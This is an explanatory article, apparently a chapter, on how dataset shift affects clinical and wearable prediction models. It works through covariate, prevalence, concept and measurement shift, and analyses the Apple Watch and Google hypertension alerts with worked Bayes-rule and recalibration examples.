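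Real data show the same pattern. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, predicted who smoked among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000 with a similar or a different age distribution. Models did worse when the ages differed. Weighting helped a linear model but harmed gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees. Gradient boosting did better than the linear model with or without an age shift, which is evidence against the common intuition that simple models handle such shifts better. Dockès and colleagues also found that removing the effect of age from every predictor made predictions worse in every configuration, because age was related to the outcome and the procedure removed useful information.

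Even a flexible model needs enough people in each region of X to learn from. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the prediction rule may need to change even when P(Y | X) does not. With finite data, a learning method may prefer a simple function that fits well where participants are common and badly where they are rare.

### How joining a study changes the risks

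Recruitment can produce any of these shifts, depending on who joins. For example, a study could use different rules to recruit from the 2,000 people with raised and normal readings.

| Who joins | Ill among participants with a raised reading | Ill among participants with a normal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| 5% of people with a raised reading, 10% with a normal one | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
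| 50% of ill people, 10% of well people | 100 of 180 (56%) | 50 of 140 (36%) |
| 10% of everyone, but only 2% of well people with a normal reading | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |

When joining the study depends only on the reading, the mix of readings differs from the population's, but the risk of illness at each reading is the same. This is a covariate shift. When joining depends only on illness, the risk at each reading is too high, but two thirds of the ill participants have a raised reading, as in the population. This is a prevalence shift, and a raised reading is still associated with a higher risk of illness.

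The last rule is plausible. People who feel ill or have a worrying reading have a reason to download a health app, and people with neither have little reason to. Few of them join, so ill people are overrepresented among participants with normal readings, which makes the marker seem protective.

A short formula covers all the rules. At any given reading,

odds of illness in the study = odds in the population × (joining rate of the ill / joining rate of the well)

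Among people with normal readings, the odds of illness in the population are 1 to 9. Under the last rule, ill people join five times as often as well people, so the odds become 5 to 9, a risk of 36%. Recruitment leaves the risk at each reading unchanged if ill and well people with that reading join at the same rate. It causes a pure prevalence shift if the ratio of the two rates differs from 1 but is the same at every reading. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, draw the same distinctions and conclude that selection on both predictors and outcome can cause any of the shifts.

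Internal validation would not reveal the problem. A model that learned the risks of 20% and 36% has an AUROC of about 0.57 among the participants, which is weak but better than chance. In the whole population its AUROC is 0.40, which is worse than chance. Researchers also cannot compute the two joining rates from the study's own data, because it has no outcomes for people who did not join.

Selection can distort the risks even when it depends on neither the predictors nor the outcome directly. Dockès and colleagues describe a model that estimates the size of a tumour from a CT scan. A larger tumour and a larger dose of contrast agent, a dye that makes tissue show up, both affect the image. If patients who received a low dose rarely enter the dataset, a given image in the study tends to come from a higher dose and a smaller tumour than the same image elsewhere. The model then underestimates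 tumours in patients with low doses. If the researchers had discarded scans because of how the image looked, the relation between image and tumour would not have changed.

### Whether the predictors cause the disease or result from it

Causal direction gives some guidance about which shift to expect in a new hospital or country. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the process that turns a cause into an effect is independent of how common each value of the cause is. Cholesterol contributes to heart attacks, so a model that predicts heart attacks from cholesterol predicts an effect from its cause. If cholesterol is higher in another country, the risk at each cholesterol level should still be the same, so this is a covariate shift. Infection raises the resting heart rate, so a model that detects infection from heart rate predicts a cause from its effect. If infections become more common, their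 effect on heart rate should still be the same, so this is a prevalence shift.

van Amsterdam turns this into a rule for clinical models. He defines a change in case mix, the clinical term for the make-up of a group of patients, as a change in the distribution of the cause. Prognostic models mostly predict an effect from its causes, so their calibration should hold and their discrimination should vary. For diagnostic models, which mostly infer a disease from its symptoms, the reverse should be true. If a common cause produces both predictor and outcome, as smoking produces yellow fingers and lung cancer, then neither measure is safe.

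A model whose calibration and discrimination both hold up in a new hospital has passed a weaker test than one for which only the measure expected to hold up did so, because stability in both suggests that the two hospitals had similar patients. However, van Amsterdam notes that changes in the mix of patients can sometimes cancel out and leave the AUROC unchanged.

He tested the rule on a published collection of cardiovascular models, using 1,170 external validations of 342 models. The change in AUROC between the original study and the validation varied 8.2 times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This fits the rule, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and they covered only 11 models. Prognostic validations can also differ from the original study in length of follow-up, which would be another source of variation.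 The collection had no usable data on calibration, so the half of the rule about calibration remains untested.

Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018) make a more direct comparison in *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models*. They predicted the result of a blood test for heart damage in emergency patients, using either a year of diagnoses and prescriptions from health records or an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They trained separate models on patients with more than eight hospital visits in the previous year and on patients with eight or fewer. The electrocardiogram models performed about equally well whichever group they were trained on. When tested on frequent visitors, the records model trained on infrequent visitors did clearly worse than the one trained on frequent visitors.

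Heart damage alters the electrocardiogram directly, whereas a list of diagnoses also reflects how often someone sees a doctor. This is encouraging for wearables, whose data reflect the body more than the use of health care. Calibration was less stable. For both kinds of model, the share of people with a positive test at the same predicted risk differed between the groups by 5 to 8 percentage points on average. The researchers call this small, but it could change many decisions, because only 12% of the infrequent visitors and 21% of the frequent ones tested positive. This difference in prevalence might explain much of the calibration gap.

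The causal rule can also fail because of how patients reach a clinic. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* restricts covariate shift to problems in which the predictors cause the outcome, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) likewise expects P(Y | X) to be stable only in that direction. In the CT example, however, the tumour causes the image, yet selecting patients on the image alone leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. Many referrals work like this, because doctors refer patients based on their symptoms. van Amsterdam's own example of a diagnostic model detects strokes on brain scans in an ordinary hospital and then in a stroke centre, which receives patients with stroke symptoms. If more severe strokes cause both clearer symptoms and clearer scans, the scans of stroke patients differ between the two places, and the model's discrimination would change as well. Causal direction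 gives a reasonable first guess, but knowledge of how people entered each dataset should be able to override it.

Most mobile health models mix the two directions. Age affects the risk of depression, and depression reduces step counts, while inactivity may worsen depression. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) works out a simpler case, in which some predictors are causes of the outcome and others are effects. P(Y | X) then carries over to a new setting only if the change of setting does not act directly on the effects. A model that uses age and steps would still hold in an older town if only the age distribution differed, but not in a town without pavements, where everyone walks less whether depressed or not.

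### Four hard cases

**An older population.** A change to an older population can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, because the type of shift depends on the model's predictors. Suppose that among people who walk 3,000 steps a day, 30% of those under 60 are depressed, compared with 10% of those over 60. If 90% of the study participants who walk this much are under 60, a model that uses only steps learns a risk of 28%. In a population where only half of them are under 60, the true risk is 20%, so the change is a concept shift for this model. If the model also uses age, the risks of 30% and 10% still hold in the new population, and the change is a covariate shift.

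**A new virus variant.** Suppose a watch alarm goes off for 80% of infected wearers and 5% of others. With 100 infections among 10,000 wearers, it goes off for 80 infected and 495 uninfected people, so 14% of alarms are correct. A variant that doubles infections to 200 but is otherwise identical causes a prevalence shift, and the share of correct alarms rises to 25%. If the variant also disturbs the heart rate less, so that only 40% of infections trigger the alarm, the alarm goes off for 80 infected and 490 uninfected people, and the share is again 14%. A company that tracked only this share would see no change, although the watch now misses 120 infections instead of 20. Vaccination can also change both how many people are infected and how ill they become.

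**A new treatment.** A treatment that changes the outcome causes concept shift for any model that leaves treatment out. Adding treatment as a predictor would turn a change in the treatment rate into a covariate shift, but only if the study included treated people and doctors chose whom to treat using only information in the model's predictors. Doctors usually have information that the predictors leave out. For example, they may give a new drug to patients who look frail, so treated and untreated patients differ in ways the predictors don't measure.

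*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, that researchers developed in hospital care and then tested in primary care, where its sensitivity and specificity were lower. The paper presents this as an example of prevalence shift, since clots are rarer among a general practitioner's patients. But a pure prevalence shift doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, so something else must have changed too. Most likely the patients also differed, for instance because clots in primary care are often at an earlier stage. Clinical researchers call this a spectrum effect, which is a change in P(X | Y).

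The framework also describes a case from the same researchers' work on sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. They picked people from the general population who matched a sleep clinic's patients on every measured characteristic, and prediction still did not work equally well in the two groups. Some of what leads a doctor to refer a patient is not recorded in the data.

Realistic versions of all four cases involve more than one kind of shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote that combined shifts are rarer than the other kinds and considered them impossible to solve. The framework includes the opposite conjecture, that causes of shift occur together more often than not. Neither claim is backed by a count, but the evidence from mobile health favours the framework's. For example, people who owned Fitbits differed in many ways from people who were given free ones.

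Care can also shift, as when staff change which tests they order and when. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) study this in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. They trained models on weekday admissions to predict deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours, then tested the models on weekend admissions. Discarding the pattern of testing made the predictions worse and the model less transportable, although developers often discard it hoping to improve transportability. Weekdays and weekends differ less than two countries do, so the advantage of keeping the pattern may not hold under larger shifts.

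### Two vocabularies

Machine-learning researchers and clinical statisticians developed their terms separately. The correspondence is only approximate.

| Term used here | Machine learning | Clinical statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Covariate shift, population drift | Different case mix |
| Prevalence shift | Prior probability shift, label shift, target shift | Different baseline risk or outcome frequency |
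| Concept shift | Concept shift, concept drift | Different baseline risk or predictor effects |

The statisticians' two terms in the last row come from regression. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) lists baseline risk and predictor effects among the things that can differ between hospitals or studies. In a logistic regression, baseline risk is the constant and predictor effects are the weights. A prevalence shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so it changes only the constant and is much easier to repair than a change in the weights.

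Usage also varies within machine learning. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that used "covariate shift" for a change in P(Y | X), and others that required P(Y | X) to stay the same. In their conclusion, they mistakenly write that P(Y | X) stays fixed under prior probability shift, although their formal definition correctly has P(X | Y) fixed. The *Unified Framework* attributes the incorrect version to earlier work.

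A more serious disagreement is whether covariate shift should require unchanged risks. The framework drops this condition and counts any change in P(X) as covariate shift, on the ground that in medicine the risks usually change too. That may well be true in practice, but a hospital then cannot tell from the term whether the model's risks are still correct, which is the main thing it needs to know. It seems clearer to keep the condition and, when the risks also change, say that two shifts occurred together. The framework also sets aside, as less relevant to clinical models, the case in which disease causes the predictors, which is hard to reconcile with its own examples of symptoms and scans.

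"Transportability" has two meanings. For clinical statisticians, it is a model's ability to give valid predictions in a population that is different from the original one but related to it. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, contrast it with reproducibility, the ability to give valid predictions in a very similar population. Both are assessed by testing the model on patients. In the causal literature, the term applies to a quantity such as P(Y | X), and researchers determine whether it transports from a diagram of assumed causes and of the places where the two populations differ. Their conclusion depends on the diagram being correct. Testing on patients requires no diagram, but the results apply to the population the patients came from.

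Nieboer and colleagues also show why statisticians separate case mix from the correctness of a model. They simulated a logistic model with one predictor and an AUROC of 0.92. When the new population had a narrower range of predictor values, the AUROC fell to 0.88 although the formula was still right. When the range was wider and the predictor's true effect was weaker, the AUROC stayed at 0.92, but it would have reached 0.96 if the model's predicted risks had been right. A statistical test based only on the drop in AUROC flagged a problem in 18% to 39% of the simulations in which the formula was right, and in 1% to 3% of those in which it was wrong.

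They conclude that differences in case mix do not affect a model's validity. That is the right view for someone who uses the predicted risk to decide on a treatment. But an emergency department that uses the model to decide which patients to examine first depends on the ranking, and a model with an AUROC of 0.88 ranks its patients less accurately than one with 0.92, whatever the reason for the drop.

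## When the disease is more or less common than in the study

A pure prevalence shift doesn't change a model's sensitivity and specificity, but it does change the probability that someone who gets an alert has the disease. The Apple Watch's hypertension notifications are a good example because Apple published the necessary figures and researchers have since applied them to the American population. Hypertension, or persistent high blood pressure, rarely causes symptoms, so many people who have it don't know.

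### Apple's validation study

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the feature in September 2025 for adults aged 22 or over who have no diagnosis of hypertension and are not pregnant. According to Apple (2025), the watch records 60 seconds of pulse signal about every two hours if the wearer is sitting still. A neural network converts each recording into features, and linear models fitted to home blood pressure readings turn those features into a risk score. After 30 days, the software averages the scores and notifies the wearer if the average passes a fixed threshold. Apple set the threshold to keep false alarms rare, so the feature misses many cases.

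Apple enrolled 2,229 adults without a hypertension diagnosis in its validation study. Some had no known risk factors, and others had past readings or other characteristics that put them at risk. For 30 days they wore the watch and measured their blood pressure at home twice a day with an arm cuff. The average of the cuff readings was the reference standard for deciding who had hypertension, defined as at least 130 mm Hg systolic (the pressure as the heart beats) or 80 diastolic (the pressure between beats). The analysis included the 1,863 people with enough usable data.

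| | Hypertension | No hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 241 | 99 |
| No alert | 344 | 1,179 |
| Total | 585 | 1,278 |

Sensitivity was 41.2% (241 / 585) and specificity was 92.3% (1,179 / 1,278). The positive predictive value was 71% (241 / 340), but that figure applies only to a group in which 31% have hypertension. Apple influenced this share by deliberately recruiting people at risk.

The requirement for usable data also removed some groups more than others. The percentages in Apple's table imply that about 30% of Black participants were left out of the analysis, compared with 13% of white participants. The table contains at least one mistake, since its percentages also imply that more women were in the analysis than in the study.

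### From prevalence to the meaning of an alert

For an alert, the odds form of Bayes' rule becomes:

odds of disease after an alert = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an alert is the alert rate among ill people divided by the alert rate among well people, or sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For the watch, it is 0.412 / 0.077 = 5.35. The likelihood ratio of no alert is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, or 0.588 / 0.923 = 0.64. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives the same two values.

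Take a wearer aged 60 or over, from a group in which 45% have hypertension without knowing it.

1. The odds before any result are 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82.
2. An alert multiplies them by 5.35, which gives 4.38.
3. Odds of 4.38 correspond to a probability of 4.38 / 5.38, or 81%.
4. Without an alert the odds are 0.82 × 0.64 = 0.52, a probability of 34%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such wearers, 450 have hypertension, and 185 of them get an alert. Of the 550 without hypertension, 42 also get one, so 185 of the 227 alerts are correct. Of the 773 people who get no alert, 265 have hypertension.

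In February 2026, Jordana Cohen, Adam Bress and colleagues published this calculation for the United States in JAMA. According to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, they took the prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension from 3,983 participants in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, who represent 127 million adults eligible to use the feature. The subgroup figures below come from University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure*. The overall prevalence is the value implied by the published results.

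| Group | Before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 or over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| All eligible adults | about 29% | 69% | 21% |

An alert to someone under 30 is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. An older person who gets no alert is still more likely to have hypertension than the average eligible adult who has never worn the watch.

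The survey covers everyone eligible to use the feature, but watch owners tend to be healthier than other people, so undiagnosed hypertension is probably rarer among them. If 20% of watch owners had it, 57% of alerts would be correct instead of 69%.

An editorial on the letter, quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*, judged the feature unsuitable for large-scale screening, because a screening test should be good at ruling a disease out and this one misses 59% of cases. Apple's reason for not presenting it as a screening test is that it works in the background and requires no action from the wearer. Who is right depends on what people do when they get no alert. If they would never have had their blood pressure checked, detecting 41% of cases is a clear gain. If the lack of an alert leads them to skip a check they would otherwise have had, some will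 be worse off. The JAMA analysis combines survey data with Apple's test results, so it contains no evidence on how wearers behave.

### Do sensitivity and specificity carry over?

Cohen and colleagues applied Apple's estimates of 41.2% and 92.3% to every age and ethnic group, and they list their reliance on these estimates as a limitation. Apple's results by blood pressure category show why this reliance could matter.

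| Average home reading | People | Received an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (below 120 and below 80) | 970 | 46 (4.7%) |
| Elevated (120 to 129 and below 80) | 308 | 53 (17.2%) |
| Stage 1 hypertension (130 to 134, or 80 to 84) | 304 | 90 (29.6%) |
| Stage 2 hypertension (135 or more, or 85 or more) | 281 | 151 (53.7%) |

The alert rate rises steadily with blood pressure. Sensitivity was 29.6% for mild (stage 1) cases and 53.7% for severe cases. The overall sensitivity is the average of these, weighted by the numbers of cases in each group, which were nearly equal in the study. In a population where 80% of cases were stage 1, the same watch and software would have a sensitivity of 0.8 × 29.6% + 0.2 × 53.7%, or 34%. Specificity similarly depends on how many people without hypertension have blood pressure just below the threshold.

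Prevalence and severity also tend to change together, because doctors define hypertension by a cut-off on a continuous scale. For example, if a population's systolic pressures follow a bell curve with a mean of 117 and a standard deviation of 12, 14% of people are at 130 or above, and 48% of those are in the stage 2 range. If the mean is 128.5, these figures rise to 45% and 65%. With Apple's alert rates for each category, sensitivity is 41% in the first population and 45% in the second, while specificity falls from 91% to 88%. Assuming that only prevalence changes is therefore an approximation for any disease defined this way.

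After adjustment for blood pressure, body mass index, sex and race, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.85), and specificity was 1.09 times as high, according to the FDA's clearance summary (FDA, 2025). Apple suggests that older users may have more advanced disease or riskier blood vessels. Assuming that 30% of the participants with hypertension and 25% of the others were 60 or over, these ratios give a sensitivity of roughly 53% in people 60 or over and 36% in younger people, and a specificity of roughly 86% and 94%.

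The next table shows the probability of hypertension under each assumption, starting from the same prevalence of 14% or 45%.

| Assumption | Under 30, alert | Under 30, no alert | 60 or over, alert | 60 or over, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates for everyone | 47% | 10% | 81% | 34% |
| Rates differ by age | 51% | 10% | 76% | 31% |
| Rates differ by blood pressure mix | 44% | 9% | 76% | 34% |

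Each correction lowers the predictive value of an alert in older people by about five points. Together they probably lower it by somewhat more, since the age ratios already adjust for blood pressure. Even so, the error is small compared with the effect of prevalence, so the main finding of the JAMA analysis still holds.

The evidence on ethnicity is weaker. FDA reports that sensitivity was 1.41 times as high in Hispanic participants as in others (1.07 to 1.88), but this could be chance because there were so many subgroup comparisons. If the difference is real, an alert to a Hispanic wearer has a higher positive predictive value than the 63% in the JAMA analysis.

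Apple and the FDA both conclude that, after adjustment, performance for Asian participants was on a par with everyone else's. The analysis included only about 200 Asian participants, and the adjusted ratio was 1.42 in favour of non-Asian participants, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.35. That interval is compatible with no difference, but also with a sensitivity less than half as high in Asian participants. PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026) shows that Japan's regulator approved the feature in November 2025 on the strength of the American study. The study met the targets of 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but it provides little evidence that Japanese users would get the same results.

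Repeated use also changes the figures. The FDA reports a specificity of 86.4% over six 30-day periods among 187 people without hypertension in a two-year study. If false alerts had occurred independently in each period, only about 62% of these people would have had none (0.923⁶). Most people who had a false alert got it in the first month, which suggests that some people have a pulse signal that resembles hypertension for another reason.

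Two alerts are therefore much weaker evidence than positive results from two independent tests. Multiplying the odds by 5.35 twice would raise the probability of hypertension for someone under 30 from 14% to 82%, but that calculation is valid only if a false alert in one month doesn't make another more likely. The FDA summary doesn't report sensitivity for the longer period. For the likelihood ratio to stay at 5.35, the feature would need to have detected 73% of people with hypertension by the end of that period.

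### Correcting a predicted risk

If a model reports a risk and only the prevalence has changed, a short formula repairs it:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease in the deployment population / odds in the study population)

In a logistic regression, this means adding the logarithm of the ratio in brackets to the constant (the intercept) and leaving the weights unchanged. The method needs only an estimate of the new prevalence, which could come from a survey that defines the disease as the study did.

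In the invented example with four predicted risks, 10% of the study population were ill, compared with 25% after the prevalence shift. The odds of illness rise from 1/9 to 1/3, so the correction multiplies everyone's odds by 3, or equivalently adds 1.10 to the intercept. For a predicted risk of 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 3, giving a corrected risk of 75%.

The covariate shift in the same example also raised the share of ill people to 21.7%. A hospital that knew only this figure might multiply everyone's odds by (0.217 / 0.783) × 9, or about 2.5.

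| Original risk | Prevalence shift: corrected | Prevalence shift: actual | Covariate shift: corrected | Covariate shift: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 11.6% | 5% |
| 30% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 51.7% | 30% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 71.4% | 50% |

The correction makes the predicted risks exactly right after the prevalence shift. After the covariate shift, the uncorrected model is already exactly right, and the corrected one predicts 347 ill people when there are 217.

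To tell the two cases apart, the hospital can run the uncorrected model on its own patients and compare the average predicted risk with the prevalence. Under the covariate shift both are 21.7%, so the model needs no correction. Under the prevalence shift the model predicts 14% on average, but the prevalence is 25%.

However, a gap does not prove that the intercept is the problem. In the earlier example, a treatment halved the risk of high-risk patients and overall prevalence fell to 6%. The correction would then lower the 5% group's predicted risk to 2.9%, although the treatment did not change their risk, and would lower the 50% group's only to 36%, although their true risk is now 25%. The formula is also only approximate when cases become milder as they become rarer, or more severe as they become more common, as with blood pressure.

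Apple Watch wearers cannot apply the correction themselves because the watch shows them an alert, not a risk estimate. The threshold is also the same for a 25-year-old as for a 70-year-old, although the same score implies very different risks. The FDA cleared the feature with a plan for future changes that would let Apple add demographic data to the model. If age became a predictor, the software could account for the higher prevalence in older people by alerting them at a lower pulse score. This would find more of their cases but also produce more false alerts in the age group that already has the most.

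### Google's detector

Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* announced a similar system in November 2026, alongside a paper in *Nature*. The system adds wrist movement and the wearer's height to the pulse signal. According to IT之家's *谷歌AI新研究* (2026), a Chinese summary of the announcement, a neural network learned from more than 490,000 hours of unlabelled recordings. The system averages the network's features over several days, and a logistic regression turns them into a probability of hypertension.

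赵 (2026) reports in *智能手表也能检测高血压了* that Google trained the system on recordings from 2,109 people and ran the final validation on 196 others. The validation volunteers came from five American clinical centres, had no history of cardiovascular disease and took no blood pressure drugs. The reference standard was a cuff that measures blood pressure repeatedly over 24 hours. The watch had a sensitivity of 65.8% and a specificity of 90.0%. An ordinary cuff reading in the clinic had the same specificity and a sensitivity of 55.3%, but the difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

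The percentages fit a group of 76 people with hypertension and 120 without. If those are the numbers, the watch found 50 of the 76 cases and the clinic cuff found 42, and the watch's sensitivity is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

Google's positive predictive value was 80.6%, compared with 70.9% for Apple, but more than half of this difference comes from prevalence. Hypertension was present in 39% of Google's participants and 31% of Apple's. Google's likelihood ratio for an alert is 0.658 / 0.10 = 6.6, which would give a predictive value of 75% at Apple's prevalence. The two differ more when there is no alert, with likelihood ratios of 0.38 for Google and 0.64 for Apple. For a person over 60 with a 45% starting probability of hypertension, the absence of an alert would lower that probability to 24% on Google's figures and 34% on Apple's. These comparisons are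 only approximate because the two companies used different reference standards and may have had different mixes of mild and severe cases.

Google also tested the watch as a second test for people whose first reading was high, and reported a predictive value of 96.7%. The reported figures are consistent with a group of 48 people, 37 of whom had hypertension. If so, the specificity of 90.9% is based on only 11 people, one of whom got a false alarm. The predictive value is high largely because the first test had already raised the prevalence to 77%. In a group with a prevalence of 14%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of 58%.

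It is less clear how well these results describe the product people wear. Mehta (2026), in *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*, reports that Google released its blood pressure trends feature on the Pixel Watch 3, 4 and 5 in September 2026. IT之家 describes the research as the core technology behind the feature. But Thng (2026), in *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features*, writes that the feature uses a model trained on billions of minutes of data, whereas 490,000 hours is about 29 million minutes. The shipped model therefore seems to be different, or at least retrained.

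Thng, a product director at Google, also mentions validation in a separate study run through Fitbit, but gives no sensitivity or specificity. Wareable's *The new experiments hint at future features that can proactively warn users* describes such a study, for which Google sought up to 10,000 Americans with a Pixel Watch 3 and planned to send some of them a 24-hour cuff. Because the participants already used Google's watch, the results could show how common undiagnosed hypertension is among wearers, a figure missing from the calculations for both companies' detectors. Google states in its small print that the feature is not a prescreener for hypertension.

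## When the device or the diagnosis is recorded differently

Measurement shift means that the same bodily state or diagnosis is recorded differently in the study and in the deployment population. For example, a new sensor or a software update may produce a different number even though the heart is beating as before. The hypertension calculations did not account for measurement shift, since they were based on the assumption that a pulse signal means the same thing on every wrist and a diagnosis means the same thing in every clinic.

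Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, write the recorded data as X = m(L), where L is a person's underlying state and m is the measuring process, which can differ from place to place. A real difference between two populations is a difference in L, and a measurement shift is a difference in m. They use "measurement shift" only for cases where recovering the old features from the new data is enough to restore the model's performance. Recovering them is not enough after a concept shift, because the model has to learn something new.

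The readings alone aren't enough to tell which of the two has happened. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) gives a numerical example. In the study, a bodily state averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor adds random error with the same standard deviation. Half of the variance in the readings is then error, so the best estimate of the state from a reading z is z/2. In the deployment population, the readings average 2, with the same spread. The first two rows below are the paper's, and the third follows by the same reasoning.

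| Explanation | Average true state | Best estimate from reading z |
|---|---|---|
| The people differ and the sensor works as before | 2 | z/2 + 1 |
| Covariate shift: the old estimate still holds at each reading | 1 | z/2 |
| The people are the same and the sensor reads 2 units too high | 0 | z/2 − 1 |

For someone with a reading of 2, the estimates are 2, 1 and 0, and more readings from the same device would not show which is correct. Researchers would need to measure the state directly, or have the same people wear the old and new devices at the same time.

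Better equipment can cause the problem too. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer medicine, in which a more sensitive scanner moves patients between disease stages without changing their health. Suppose 84 of 100 early-stage patients survive, and 40 of 100 late-stage patients do. Twenty of the early-stage patients, 12 of whom survive, have tumours that have spread too little for the old scanner to detect. A better scanner detects the spread, and these 20 are reclassified as late-stage. Survival rises to 90% in the early stage (72 of 80) and 43% in the late stage (52 of 120), although the same 124 people survive. A model that learned the old rates would predict about 115 survivors instead of 124.

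### How one body gives different numbers

Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, is a common predictor of stress and illness. Clinics calculate it from the heart's electrical signal, while watches use the pulse at the wrist. Health Tech World's *Heart rate variability on smartwatch and clinical testing measures differ* reports that Tenan and his team simulated how the signal changes as blood travels from the heart to the arm. They concluded that the watch measures something different from the clinical quantity, though it may still be useful. Training a model on one measurement and running it on the other therefore causes a measurement shift, even if both devices work perfectly.

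A software update can change a device's readings for the same person. In R-bloggers' *Changes in Apple Health Export* (2021), an Apple Watch owner plotted their daily resting heart rate back to 2017 and found a sudden rise after upgrading to version 7 of the watch's software. The owner attributes the rise to how Apple calculates the figure. The graph also shows higher values every winter, and the rise began around December 2020, so the season may account for part of it.

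An update can change the values a device reports for past dates. Hassan Dawood, a research fellow at a Boston hospital, exported his heart rate variability data from his Apple Watch in September 2020 and again in April 2021. According to 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, the comparison covered December 2018 to September 2020 in both exports. *Exporting the same data from a wearable twice*, a post from the smartphone research platform Beiwe, describes the two sets of values as strikingly different and attributes this to changing algorithms. A model developed on the first export could therefore give different predictions for the same person on the same days when run on the second.

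Step counts depend heavily on the algorithm used. *Stepping towards More Intuitive Physical Activity Metrics with Wrist-Worn Accelerometry* notes that makers of consumer wearables do not share their algorithms with researchers. *Self-Supervised Machine Learning to Characterize Step Counts from Wrist-Worn Accelerometers* tested several open algorithms in daily life and found average errors of 64% to 231%, compared with 12.5% for its own new method. On a day of 6,000 steps, a 64% error is 3,840 steps, more than three times the gap in daily steps between people who owned a Fitbit and people who received one from All of Us.

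One remedy is to run the same algorithm on every participant's raw signal. *Predictive performance of wearable sensors for mortality risk in older adults* did this for UK Biobank and for the American survey behind the ten-hour rule, but it still cleaned the two datasets differently, dropping days with less than 16 hours of wear only from the American data. The remedy also requires raw signals, and 9to5Mac notes that the Apple Watch exports data only after filtering.

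Devices also differ in what they record and how often. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Unified Representations from Heterogeneous Data for Robust Heart Rate Modeling*, show that two popular running watches, from Garmin and Coros, record different features. Researchers who combine such data usually keep only the features that all devices share, at the slowest sampling rate, and so lose information. Huang and colleagues instead hid features at random during training, so that their model learned to work when features are missing. Their full method, which also uses each person's workout history, beat existing methods by 15% and 17% on two datasets. The task was to predict heart rate during exercise, so the result may not apply to predicting disease.

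### Constant errors and random errors

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, worked out which differences matter. They describe the new measurement W of a quantity X as

W = ψ + θX + ε

Here ψ is a constant offset, θ stretches or shrinks the scale, and ε is random error. In simulations, a logistic model with one predictor was fitted to 2,000 people and tested on 2,000 others whose measurements followed a different version of the formula. The calibration slope in the table is 1 if the predicted risks are spread out correctly, below 1 if they are too extreme and above 1 if they are too close together.

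| Measurement in use, compared with the study | AUROC in the study | AUROC in use | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same, with the same random error | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Constant offset added | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| More random error | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.4 |
| Less random error | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.1 |

In the first row, random error does not harm calibration because it is equally large in development and in use. When error is larger in use, the model ranks people less accurately and is overconfident. At a calibration slope of 0.4, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 70%. When error is smaller in use, ranking improves but the model is underconfident, so a predicted risk of 60% corresponds to a true risk of about 78%. A hospital that replaces its devices with better ones may therefore have to recalibrate its models.

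The constant offset doesn't change the ranking or the slope, but here it makes the average predicted risk too low. In the invented depression formula, each thousand daily steps lowers the score by 0.2, so if a new watch counts 2,000 extra steps a day for everybody, every score falls by 0.4. The predicted risk for a person with a heart rate of 75 and 3,000 true steps drops from 29% to 21%, below a treatment threshold of 25%, even though the person hasn't changed. If the developers had also used the new watch in the study, fitting would have raised the constant from −2 to −1.6, and this person's predicted risk would still be 29%.

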